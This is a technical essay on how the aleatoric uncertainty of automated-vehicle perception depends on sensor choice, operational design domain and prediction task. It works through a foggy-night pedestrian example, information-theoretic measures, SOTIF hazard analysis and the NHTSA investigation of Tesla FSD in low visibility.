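# Aleatoric Uncertainty as Relative to Sensor Choice and Operational Design Domain in Hazard Analysis

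## Perception errors, two kinds of uncertainty and hazard analysis

Automated vehicles detect pedestrians, other vehicles and lane markings with learned perception components, usually neural networks that engineers train on labelled camera images or other sensor data. Safety engineers classify the networks' errors by cause. They attribute an error to aleatoric uncertainty if the input does not contain enough information to determine the answer, and to epistemic uncertainty if the training left out something the network needed. This classification influences which measure engineers choose against a given danger, and it depends on which sensors they put on the car and the conditions in which they allow it to drive.

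Suppose a car is driving at night, in fog, on an unlit road, with only a camera to sense the road ahead. A pedestrian in a dark coat steps onto the road, the car's detection network misses her, and the car does not brake.

### From light to harm

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) divides an automated driving system into perception, planning and control, and treats perception as a kind of measurement with its own uncertainty. In the fog, the image degrades before any of these components runs. Water droplets scatter the headlight beam, so less light reaches the pedestrian, and they weaken the little that her coat reflects back. Droplets just ahead of the car also scatter light straight into the lens. The camera chip receives a bright haze in which she differs very slightly from her background, and it converts the haze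 into pixel values that each carry a small random error. Once that error is as large as the difference, an image with her in it looks the same as an image of the empty road.

The network converts the pixels into a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. The pedestrian's box scores too low or never appears. The planner then receives the same list it would on an empty road, so it maintains speed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such a miss leaves no trace at run time, and that a detector can lose recall (the share of real objects it finds) in bad weather while its confidence scores stay unchanged. Low confidence is therefore an unreliable warning of missed objects. In one night scene from *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the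 detector found a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses around it.

A single missed frame seldom hurts anyone, because a downstream tracker retains objects from earlier frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through the case of a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses and a physics-based calculation gives five further misses before the crash. This margin exists only for objects the detector has already found, so it does not protect the pedestrian in the fog if the pedestrian never scored above the detection threshold.

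Whether failing to detect a pedestrian leads to harm depends on where the pedestrian is, which an average miss rate does not show. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that missing someone in a distant crowd matters less than missing someone directly in front of the vehicle, and that evaluations should concentrate on the area near the vehicle.

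The example is invented, but the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating a similar problem with Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a camera-only driver assistance system that a human driver has to supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and records the agency's decision of 18 March 2026 to upgrade the investigation to an engineering analysis. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the fatal crash killed a pedestrian. The agency is concerned with reduced visibility in general, including glare, so the nine crashes are not all cases of fog at night. NHTSA's letter to Tesla that July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common.

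### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if we fully knew the true relation between the given inputs and the answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that relation, for instance because there is too little training data or it comes from the wrong conditions. "Noise" and "ignorance" are short names for the two.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both. A dictionary resolves the second uncertainty, but even the best possible model of the coin gives only a probability.

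For the car, the fog is a clear case of noise, because it has erased the pedestrian's outline and the same pixels could have come from an empty road. Suppose instead that on a clear afternoon the camera takes a sharp picture of a man in a wheelchair, but the network does not report him because the training set held no wheelchair users. This is a clear case of ignorance, because the picture contains everything needed for the right answer. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020) makes much the same distinction, tracing aleatoric uncertainty to sensor properties such as range, resolution and noise, and epistemic uncertainty to a dataset that is too small or does not represent the conditions of use.

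We can classify a single error by considering whether an ideal predictor, which receives the same inputs as the real network and makes the best possible use of them, would also make it. The error is a noise-driven failure if the ideal predictor would sometimes make it, as with the miss in fog, and an ignorance-driven failure if the ideal predictor would avoid it, as with the missed wheelchair user.

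Real misses are harder to classify because nobody has the ideal predictor. If the fog were slightly thinner and left a faint outline in the pixels, but the training set held few foggy nights, the network would still miss the pedestrian and the log would look the same. The miss would now come from too little relevant training data. Published losses of accuracy in bad weather are ambiguous in the same way. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* treats clear daytime as the detector's normal domain and measures how well it performs in fog, rain and night, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliar images and some from images that contain too little information. The study attributes the loss to poorer visibility and changed lighting, which does not separate the two causes.

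### Entropy and Bayes error

Two quantities make the idea of noise measurable, and a coin is enough to explain both. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. Each possible outcome $y$ with probability $p(y)$ contributes according to

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with heads on both sides has none.

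The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach with the given inputs. Any method of guessing the fair coin is wrong half the time, so the Bayes error is 50%. For the bent coin, the best method is to guess "heads" on every toss, which gives a Bayes error of 10%.

The coin calculation also applies to camera frames. If one in ten of the foggy frames that look exactly like the network's current input contains a pedestrian, the entropy is again 0.47 bits and the Bayes error is again 10 percent. Answering "nobody there" every time achieves this minimum error, but every error is then a missed pedestrian. If only half of the car's frames are foggy in this way and the other half are clear enough to determine the answer, the entropy averages about 0.23 bits and the Bayes error 5 percent. The average entropy is called the conditional entropy, $H(Y|X)$, which is the uncertainty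 about the answer $Y$ that remains, on average, once the input $X$ is known.

The Bayes error weights misses and false alarms equally, although they are not equally bad on the road. A designer who is more worried about misses can have the car slow down for all of those foggy frames. The car then misses no pedestrians in them, but nine of every ten slowdowns are unnecessary. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and no setting removes both. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* shows how severe this tradeoff can be with a real detector. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, set to limit misses to 20 percent, the detector produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image. It was not an ideal predictor, so some of those false alarms must be due to epistemic uncertainty.

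These numbers don't distinguish noise from ignorance. If a coin has the same face on both sides and nobody knows which face, the sensible forecast is fifty-fifty, with an entropy of 1 bit, just as for the fair coin. Yet one toss removes all uncertainty about this coin, while a thousand tosses of the fair coin make its next toss no easier to predict. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that once a predictor has averaged over its candidate hypotheses, its final probability no longer shows how much of the uncertainty is noise and how much is ignorance. A pedestrian score of 0.5 doesn't show this either.

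### What a hazard analysis does

In a hazard analysis, engineers identify how a system could cause harm, trace each possible harm to its causes, judge the risk (how bad the harm would be and how likely), and assign measures that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A fault tree is an established tool for tracing the causes. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) describes how to build one by starting from an undesired event at the top and working down until the causes cannot be split further. For the car in the fog, the top event is a collision with a pedestrian. The causes below it are, in order, "the car did not brake", "no pedestrian on the planner's list" and "score below the threshold". The tree then branches into two possible causes of the low score, an image with no usable trace of the pedestrian and a network that never learned how people look in fog.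 Gansch and Adee add that the links in such a tree are deterministic, which is a limitation for a component that fails on some frames and succeeds on others.

The lens, chip, wiring and software in this tree all work as built. Traditional functional safety, the subject of the standard ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, so a second standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or in the performance of the electrical and electronic parts that do it. The car in the fog may have both: a camera and network that cannot find people at very low contrast, and a specification that omits how the car should behave when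 it cannot see.

The insufficiency is present on every drive and does no harm on most of them. It takes a triggering condition, meaning a condition in the driving scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour through the insufficiency. Here that condition is the fog. (NHTSA's letter to Tesla also speaks of "triggering conditions", but means the conditions that set off the car's own detector of poor visibility.)

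The triggering conditions an analysis has to cover depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, such as road type, speed, light and weather. The domain can be narrow, such as daytime driving on dry motorways, or very wide, such as any public road in any weather. Arnez and colleagues explain that designers set this limit because nobody can account for every detail of the real world at design time, so they pick a subset of situations and base the safety requirements on it.

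Within the domain, ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) summarises the aim as evaluating and reducing the risk in known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Fog at night is a hazardous scenario that any competent team would know about. The missing wheelchair users could stay unknown until a test or an accident reveals them.

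### The rule of thumb

A common rule of thumb for the fork at the bottom of the tree is to tolerate noise and remedy ignorance with data. It follows almost directly from the usual definitions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman introduce aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part of the total and epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) disputes equating epistemic with reducible uncertainty but documents how widely the field relies on doing so. The most-cited definition, from a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal, describes epistemic uncertainty as what can be "explained away given enough data", and active-learning systems, which choose their own training examples, select inputs with high epistemic uncertainty for more sampling.

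The rule is a sensible guide to spending an engineering budget. More pictures of wheelchair users will teach the network to detect them, whereas more pictures of fog so thick that a pedestrian leaves no trace in the image will teach it, at best, how often someone is standing in such fog. Engineers therefore accept that noise will cause errors and design the rest of the system to limit the harm, for example by slowing the car or alerting a human driver. Tesla's degradation detection, the function at the centre of the NHTSA investigation, is one such measure and is supposed to recognise when the cameras see badly and warn the driver in time. Its record so far is not encouraging, since by Tesla's own analysis an update to the function might have affected three of the nine crashes.

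The same cars also give a reason to doubt the first half of the rule. Tesla used radar alongside the cameras until mid-2021, when it began moving to cameras alone. NHTSA has not found that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Still, the system's inputs were a design decision, and the ideal predictor described earlier is ideal only for the inputs it is given. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both uncertainties, agrees with the rule of thumb in recommending more samples to reduce epistemic uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, however, it recommends measuring more features per sample, whereas under the rule, engineers would tolerate the noise. If the noise that hid the pedestrian is irreducible only for this camera in this weather, engineers may not have to tolerate it.

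## Why noise is irreducible only for given inputs and a given domain

Engineers chose the camera that failed to show the pedestrian in the fog, and they decided to let the car drive on foggy nights. It follows from the definition of aleatoric uncertainty that both decisions affect the amount of noise.

### Noise as a function of sensors and domain

The definition of aleatoric uncertainty takes the inputs as given, but engineers choose them. The sensor suite, $S$, is everything the perception component receives: the sensors, their resolution, the preprocessing and any derived features. The same stretch of road produces a different input, $X_S$, for each suite. The operational design domain, $D$, determines which situations the car can meet and, together with the traffic and weather inside it, how often it meets them. Suite and domain therefore fix how often each input occurs with each answer,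 and conditional entropy depends on nothing else. The amount of noise is a function of the two:

$$A(S, D) = H_D(Y \mid X_S) = \sum_x p_D(x)\, H_D(Y \mid X_S = x).$$

Here $p_D(x)$ is the share of frames in the domain that look like $x$. The symbol $A(S, D)$ is shorthand introduced for this argument, not standard notation.

In the earlier example, half of the car's frames are foggy and one foggy frame in ten contains a pedestrian. With the camera alone, $A(S, D)$ is about 0.23 bits. If the operator keeps the car in the garage on most foggy nights, so that only one frame in twenty is foggy, $A(S, D)$ falls to about 0.02 bits, although each remaining foggy frame is as uncertain as before. If half of the frames are still foggy but the car drives only on a motorway, where one foggy frame in a thousand contains a pedestrian, it is about 0.006 bits. Adding a hypothetical sensor that detects people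 perfectly in any fog would reduce it to zero in all three domains.

None of these changes involve the network. $A(S, D)$ has no term for the training data, so the rule of thumb is right that more pictures of the same kind do not reduce noise. They only bring the real network closer to the ideal predictor for the same inputs. Changing the sensors or the domain can still reduce noise, so it is a mistake to conclude that nothing will.

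The noise also depends on which answer $Y$ we choose to predict. On a clear afternoon, a sharp picture of a woman standing at the kerb leaves no entropy about whether someone is there, but it does not show whether she will step into the road. If one in five people who look like this in a picture steps into the road, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits. A short video might leave less, because it shows whether she is slowing down. A complete statement about noise names the sensor suite, the domain and the prediction task, because an uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to all three.

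Design decisions affect how much even physically random noise matters. Gansch and Adee note that the world is inherently probabilistic at a very fine scale because of quantum mechanics, and they count free will among the limits to determinism. Both affect what a car's camera records. The number of photons that reach the camera's chip during an exposure varies at random. A pixel that collects 100 photons on average typically varies by about 10, or 10 percent, and one that collects 10,000 varies by about 100, or 1 percent. No design can remove this randomness, but a wider lens reduces its relative effect by collecting more photons. The car also needs to know whether a pedestrian is on the road, which doesn't depend on the photon count, and a sensor that doesn't rely on the headlights may still detect her.

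Free choice is the harder case because the outcome itself may be undecided. If the woman at the kerb has not made up her mind, no sensor can detect her decision, so $A(S, D)$ for "will she step out?" stays above zero for every suite. The argument still holds, because it concludes only that the amount of noise depends on the suite and the domain, not that some suite can always remove it. Engineers can have the car slow down until it could stop if she stepped out, so that the planner no longer needs to predict what she will do.

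### Earlier versions of the idea

Reliability engineers defined aleatoric uncertainty relative to the modeller well before the current interest in neural networks. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (another word for aleatoric) if the modeller does not. They consider the labels useful for showing which uncertainties engineers could reduce.

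On this account, uncertainty can switch between aleatoric and epistemic while the analysis is under way. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 ICLR Blogposts review of conflicting definitions, applies the same reasoning to a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. Its uncertainty counts as epistemic while it can still ask, aleatoric when it stops, and epistemic again if it generates another question. Similarly, as a car approaches a pedestrian, each new frame comes from a shorter distance and may contain an outline that the last one lacked. Uncertainty that is irreducible given the current frame may therefore be reducible given the next half-second of frames.

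According to ICLR Blogposts, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen conclude that the label is a subjective choice that communicates what the modeller intends to reduce. Taken literally, this would let an engineer who has never heard of thermal cameras call the fog noise irreducible while a better-informed colleague calls it reducible, and neither would be wrong. Stating the baseline sensor suite and domain removes much of this subjectivity. The engineers still choose both, but once they have, the road and the sensors determine the amount of noise.

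They can be mistaken about that fact. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, observe that the two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact in engineering. In their example of wind loads on a building, engineers estimate the statistics of the wind from historical records, so their model of the randomness is itself epistemically uncertain. The same is true of the statement that one foggy frame in ten contains a pedestrian, because that figure comes from counting frames, and a small sample of foggy nights gives a poor estimate of $A(S, D)$.

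The label also affects the calculations. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another, and that an analyst who models it wrongly may overlook this dependence. For example, with the coin that has the same unknown face on both sides, the chance of two heads in a row is 50 percent, not 25 percent, because the second toss must match the first. If two cameras feed copies of a network that never learned to recognise wheelchair users, both copies will tend to miss the same wheelchair user, and multiplying their average miss rates would make the pair look much safer than it is.

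Gansch and Adee describe aleatory uncertainty as irreducible "for a given choice of a probabilistic model". They imagine a universe with only two planets. Given the planets' positions and velocities, Newton's laws determine every later position, so this model contains no randomness. Someone could instead record the planets' positions on many occasions and calculate how often each region of space contains one. In this second model, a planet's position at a given moment is random, although the planets move exactly as before. The two models use different information, and the Newtonian model corresponds to a car with a richer input $X_S$.

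Reducing the total uncertainty requires new information. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies Press review of a method for assessing earthquake hazards, gives an example in which analysts change the model without learning anything. One model treats earthquakes in a region as striking at random. A more detailed model attributes them to individual faults, whose number, location and state of stress are uncertain. Since little is known about the faults, the total uncertainty about future earthquakes is about the same in both models, but far more of it counts as epistemic in the detailed one. *Treatment of Uncertainty* raises the concern that some decisions would then depend on an arbitrary choice of model. Similarly, reclassifying the fog noise as "missing information about the pedestrian" makes nobody safer unless the car receives that information.

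Hüllermeier and Waegeman show what happens when it does. They plot two classes of examples along a single feature, where the classes overlap. In the overlap, even a perfect predictor cannot tell which class an example belongs to. They then add a second feature, which spreads the points over a plane, and a line now separates the classes completely. For the car, the classes could be foggy scenes with and without a pedestrian, the first feature the brightness of a patch of the image, and the second the temperature of the same patch. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not absolute notions and depend on the setting, by which they mean the inputs, the possible answers, the set of models the learner can choose from, and the probability distribution that generates the data. (They add that extra features usually make the model harder to learn, so some of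 the noise may return as ignorance.)

If one extra feature removes some noise, enough of them might remove all of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat the uncertainty of a coin toss as irreducible except for Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the complete state of the universe and can calculate its future. Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, concludes that in a deterministic universe, aleatoric uncertainty would not exist if we counted the choice of features as part of the choice of model, because all uncertainty would come from choosing the wrong features. The earthquake review quotes a similar view, which it attributes to leading philosophers of science, that there is only one kind of uncertainty and it stems from lack of knowledge. On either view, no uncertainty seems to qualify as aleatoric.

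But the demon is a predictor with an unusually good sensor suite. $A(S, D)$ is zero for that suite and positive for a camera in fog. Dewolf similarly notes that nobody can measure the state of every object in the universe, so the available features are always a coarse summary. He leaves open whether aleatoric uncertainty should be absolute or relative to the choice of features. The relative notion is more useful to engineers because it describes the uncertainty that remains with the sensors they can buy.

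Under the relative notion, uncertainty can count as noise even when nothing is still random, which may seem odd. The earthquake review points out that before a coin toss all the uncertainty is aleatory, while after the toss, with the coin still covered, the same amount of uncertainty is epistemic. A rational person, it adds, would bet the same way in both cases. The pedestrian in the fog is like the covered coin, since she is already standing on the road. Uncertainty about her presence still counts as noise here, because no amount of learning from camera images would reveal her. The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty doesn't affect the bet, but it matters to someone who can uncover the coin or add a sensor to the car.

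### Which data count as available

Like the inputs, the training data are something engineers choose, and "more data" can mean several things. Young shows that the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty breaks down if this is left vague. The starting point is the usual way of splitting the total. Let $T$ be the training data and $J$ an unknown fact on which the answer $Y$ depends, such as which of several candidate relations between input and answer is the true one. For a given query,

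$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid T)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(Y \mid J, T)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J; Y \mid T)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric term is the uncertainty about $Y$ that would remain if $J$ were known. The epistemic term is the mutual information between $J$ and $Y$, which is the number of bits by which knowing $J$ would reduce the uncertainty about $Y$. If $J$ is the complete relation between $X_S$ and $Y$, then $A(S, D)$ is the aleatoric term for the true relation, averaged over the inputs in the domain.

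To make precise the rival definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that disappears with more training data, Young introduces acquisition classes. An acquisition class $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of plans for collecting further observations, and it always includes the plan of collecting nothing. The epistemic uncertainty that is irreducible relative to the class is the lowest level that any of its plans can approach, with any budget $k$:

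$$\mathrm{EU}_\infty^{\mathcal{C}} = \inf_{a \in \mathcal{C},\; k \ge 0} I(J; Y \mid T, Z^a_{1:k}),$$

where $Z^a_{1:k}$ stands for the $k$ observations that plan $a$ yields. Adding plans to the class can lower this level but never raise it.

Young then constructs a case in which the class is decisive. It amounts to a machine with two buttons. The left button tosses a fair coin inside the machine and displays the result. The right button always displays the same face, which the manufacturer chose by a secret coin toss. All the training data come from the left button, and the task is to predict what the right button will display.

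The uncertainty about the right button is 1 bit. According to the equation, all of it is epistemic, because anyone who knew the manufacturer's secret would have no uncertainty. Pressing the right button once removes the full bit, but pressing the left button a million times removes none of it, because the left button has nothing to do with the secret.

In a noisy version, the right button displays the secret face only nine times in ten. The total is still 1 bit, but 0.47 bits are aleatoric (the entropy of the bent coin) and 0.53 bits are epistemic. Pressing the left button changes neither figure. Each press of the right button gives a clue to the secret face and multiplies Young's upper bound on the epistemic part by 0.6, so the bound is below 0.01 bits after ten presses. Pressing either button more times does not reduce the 0.47 aleatoric bits.

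In the original machine, the two standard ways of identifying epistemic uncertainty conflict. The missing bit is epistemic according to the equation, which gives an aleatoric term of zero. But more training data of the same kind never reduce that bit, so under the definition it would have to be aleatoric. A defender of the definition could reply that "reducible" was always supposed to mean reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young accepts this repair but points out that the defender then concedes that nobody can call an uncertainty reducible without naming the data that would reduce it.

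Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even if $J$ is known. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source, and mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source. The missed wheelchair user is a plausible example of mechanism-reducible uncertainty. If the manufacturer records training images only on motorways, another million of them will contain hardly any wheelchair users, while a modest number of images from town centres could teach the network to detect them. A car that misses faint outlines in thin fog because its training set held too few foggy nights needs only more recordings from the same source, provided they include some foggy nights. Young shows, however, that the number required grows very large when the relevant condition is rare.

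In Young's constructions, the training data can come from different places, but the inputs that describe each case stay the same. The one example with a sensor concerns observations that create epistemic uncertainty. Applying acquisition classes to the choice of sensors is therefore an extension of the idea, not one of Young's results. It requires a class whose plans can change the sensor suite or the domain as well as collect training data. The aleatoric part then also depends on the class. The noise in dense fog is irreducible if the class contains only plans for collecting more camera images, from whatever place or weather, but reducible if it also contains a plan to fit a sensor that can detect people through the fog.

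Adding a sensor differs from adding training data in one way that matters for safety. Engineers collect training data before the car goes on sale, and the network keeps what it learned from them. An additional sensor has to supply its information on every drive, so the noise returns whenever that sensor is dirty, blinded or broken.

### Whether two categories are enough

Two papers from 2025 question whether the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are enough to describe uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use the two words for many distinct quantities. For instance, "aleatoric uncertainty" can refer to the entropy of a model's predictions after unlimited training, the randomness in the process that produces the training data, the randomness in the test data, or an average that a partly trained model computes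 from its own predictions. These quantities are equal in special cases but differ in general.

Measurements on real models also separate the two kinds of uncertainty poorly. In a comparison reported in ICLR Blogposts, Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods that each produce separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For every method, the two estimates ranked the inputs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. An output labelled "aleatoric" may therefore be high because the image is unlike the network's training data. This is a strong reason not to take $A(S, D)$ from a network's own estimates. $A(S, D)$ itself is still a specific quantity, the randomness of the answer given the inputs in the domain where the car drives, and it does not depend on the network.

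A more serious difficulty arises when a network is too simple for its task. A model that can only fit straight lines will make errors on a curved relation between input and answer, even after unlimited training. ICLR Blogposts describes a dispute over whether such errors are aleatoric, because no amount of data removes them, or epistemic, because a more flexible model would. They are epistemic if noise is defined as what an ideal predictor would still face. The other half of the rule of thumb, that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, then also needs correcting, because removing these errors requires a better model.

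Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available decision. The irreducible part is the loss that would remain after unlimited new data, and the rest is reducible. This split depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy for acquiring data, which serves the same purpose as Young's acquisition class. Their measure is the entropy if the loss is a logarithmic penalty on predicted probabilities, and the variance if the loss is the squared error of a numerical prediction.

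For the car, a more informative loss would assign 100 units to a missed pedestrian and 1 unit to a needless slowdown. In fog where one frame in ten contains a pedestrian, driving on has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units per frame, and slowing down has one of 0.9 units. Slowing down is the better decision, so the uncertainty is its expected loss, 0.9 units. On a road where only one such frame in 10,000 contains a pedestrian, driving on has an expected loss of 0.01 units and becomes the better decision. This measure may be more useful than entropy in a hazard analysis because it accounts for how bad each error is. Like entropy, it depends on the sensor suite and the domain because it is calculated from how often each input occurs with each answer.

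## Finer resolution, more features and different sensors

Changing the sensor suite reduces noise only if the new inputs contain information about the pedestrian that the old ones lacked. Fog is only one cause of lost information in a camera image, and a remedy for one cause often does not help with another.

### Where a camera loses information

The first loss can occur in the scene itself. If the pedestrian is behind a parked van, no light travels from her to the camera, so a better camera in the same position would not capture her either. A sensor with a different line of sight could detect her. *R-LiViT* (2025) is a dataset recorded from one such position, the roadside, with visible-light cameras, thermal cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

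In fog the pedestrian is in view but has almost no contrast, and brighter headlights help little because they also brighten the haze. A gated camera emits a flash of near-infrared light and keeps its shutter closed until light from a chosen distance has had time to return, so it excludes most of the light that nearby droplets scatter back. Radar uses wavelengths of a few millimetres, far larger than a fog droplet, so it passes through fog with little loss. A thermal camera needs no headlights because it records the heat that the pedestrian's body emits. But the radiation it detects has a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, roughly the size of a fog droplet, so dense fog weakens it too.

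Dirt, snow or raindrops on the lens hide part of the scene even in clear air. A wiper, or a second camera elsewhere on the car, can recover it. According to *R-LiViT*, visible-light detection also gets worse in darkness and in overexposed scenes, for instance when headlights shine into the lens. Once a pixel reaches its maximum value, more light can't raise it, which erases any difference between a pedestrian and the glare around her. A second picture with a shorter exposure would preserve that difference. In the dark, a longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves.

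Even a perfect image loses detail when the chip divides it into pixels. Consider a camera that is 1,920 pixels wide and has a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees. Its focal length, measured in pixels, is $960/\tan 30^\circ \approx 1{,}663$. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall at a distance of 100 m therefore has a height in the image of

$$1{,}663 \times \frac{1.7}{100} \approx 28 \text{ pixels.}$$

A person half a metre wide who appears 28 pixels tall at 100 m fits into a box of about 235 pixels. Halving the resolution in each direction makes the person 14 pixels tall, in a box of 59. The car then has to come 50 m closer before the person is 28 pixels tall again, which takes 1.8 seconds at 100 km/h. On a clear day, a height of 14 pixels may be enough to recognise a person, but not to see which way they are looking. In thick fog, even 280 would be useless, because fitting more pixels on the same chip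 neither collects more light nor restores the contrast.

Engineers often discard resolution that the chip has recorded, because smaller images need less computation. Two studies of detection in bad weather shrank their camera images, *SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) to 800 by 400 pixels and *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) to 640 by 320. Shrinking the 1,920-pixel-wide image to 640 pixels wide would leave the pedestrian 9 pixels tall.

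Radar processing can discard even more. Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026), in *RADE-Net*, explain that the conventional method keeps only reflections above a threshold, which leaves very few points on a pedestrian. They instead started from the full signal of 260 MB per frame and compressed it to 21 MB while preserving information about speed and height. Their detector reached an average precision of 64.1 for cars, against 47.4 for an earlier radar detector. (Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.) The network was also new, so the richer signal may account for only part of the gain.

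A detector that looks at one frame at a time also ignores the information in earlier frames. If nothing moved, averaging nine frames would reduce the random error in each pixel to a third, and a pedestrian too faint to detect in any single frame might become visible. On a moving car, the software first has to align the frames.

*JUCAL* points out that repeated measurements make the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty ambiguous. In its example, measuring a hospital patient more often reduces aleatoric uncertainty if the patient's whole record counts as one training example, but reduces epistemic uncertainty if each measurement counts as a separate example. The baseline for the car therefore has to specify whether an input is one frame or a sequence.

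Software cannot undo any of these losses afterwards. If a scene with the pedestrian and a scene without her produce the same pixel values, any program for sharpening, upscaling or defogging turns them into the same processed image. For every processing step $g$,

$$H(Y \mid g(X)) \ge H(Y \mid X).$$

A defogging network may well produce a sharp picture of an empty road, but the sharp detail comes from its training images. The network would have produced the same picture if a pedestrian had been standing there.

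Processing can still help a real detector by making the information in the input easier to use. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five lidar detectors in falling snow, which appears in a lidar scan as stray points. On recordings from Michigan, a filter that removed these points improved the AP of the detectors, which had been trained only on clear-weather data, by 6.72 percent on average. The filter used only the scan itself, so an ideal predictor would have gained nothing from it. The errors it removed must therefore have come from epistemic uncertainty. The filter made almost no difference on a Canadian dataset, where Yang and Bos had first fine-tuned the detectors on half of the recordings.

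### What a second sensor adds

Let $X_1$ be the camera's input and $X_2$ the input from a second sensor. The second sensor reduces the noise by

$$H(Y \mid X_1) - H(Y \mid X_1, X_2) = I(Y; X_2 \mid X_1).$$

The right-hand side is the information the second sensor adds about the answer once the camera's input is known. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to show that an extra input never increases aleatoric uncertainty on average. The average stays the same only if the extra input adds no information about the answer to what the existing inputs provide.

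A sensor's performance on its own is a poor guide to how much it will reduce aleatoric uncertainty when added to a system. A second camera mounted beside the first works just as well, but it adds very little because the same fog obscures its view. An instrument that measures only fog density cannot detect a person, but it can reduce the uncertainty about whether someone is on the road, because a camera image with no visible outline of a person is better evidence of an empty road in thin fog than in thick fog.

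Suppose a pedestrian is present in half of a set of foggy scenes, and a camera and a thermal camera each report either "pedestrian" or "nobody". Whether or not a pedestrian is present, the camera is wrong 20 percent of the time, the thermal camera is wrong 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Adding the thermal camera to the camera reduces the entropy from 0.72 to 0.36 bits and the Bayes error from 20 to 10 percent.

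The thermal camera alone also has a Bayes error of 10 percent. When the two sensors disagree, the best guess is whatever the thermal camera reports, so the ordinary camera never changes the guess. Adding it therefore doesn't lower the Bayes error, but it does reduce the remaining entropy from 0.47 bits to 0.36.

Adding the ordinary camera helps identify the scenes where the car should be careful. The two cameras agree in 74 percent of scenes, and are wrong in 2.7 percent of those. In the 26 percent where they disagree, the best guess is wrong 31 percent of the time. A car that slows down whenever either camera reports a pedestrian misses 2 percent of pedestrians, compared with 10 percent if it relies on the thermal camera alone. However, it also slows down in 28 percent of empty scenes instead of 10 percent. These figures hold only if the cameras' errors are independent. A second sensor helps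 less if it tends to fail at the same time as the first.

The identity describes an average, so a new sensor can still increase the uncertainty about a particular scene. *JUCAL* illustrates this with a flat of 1,000 square feet priced at 10 million dollars. A sale looks almost impossible from the size and price alone, so there is little uncertainty. If the buyer learns that the flat is a penthouse on Park Avenue, the chance of a sale moves closer to 50 percent and the uncertainty rises.

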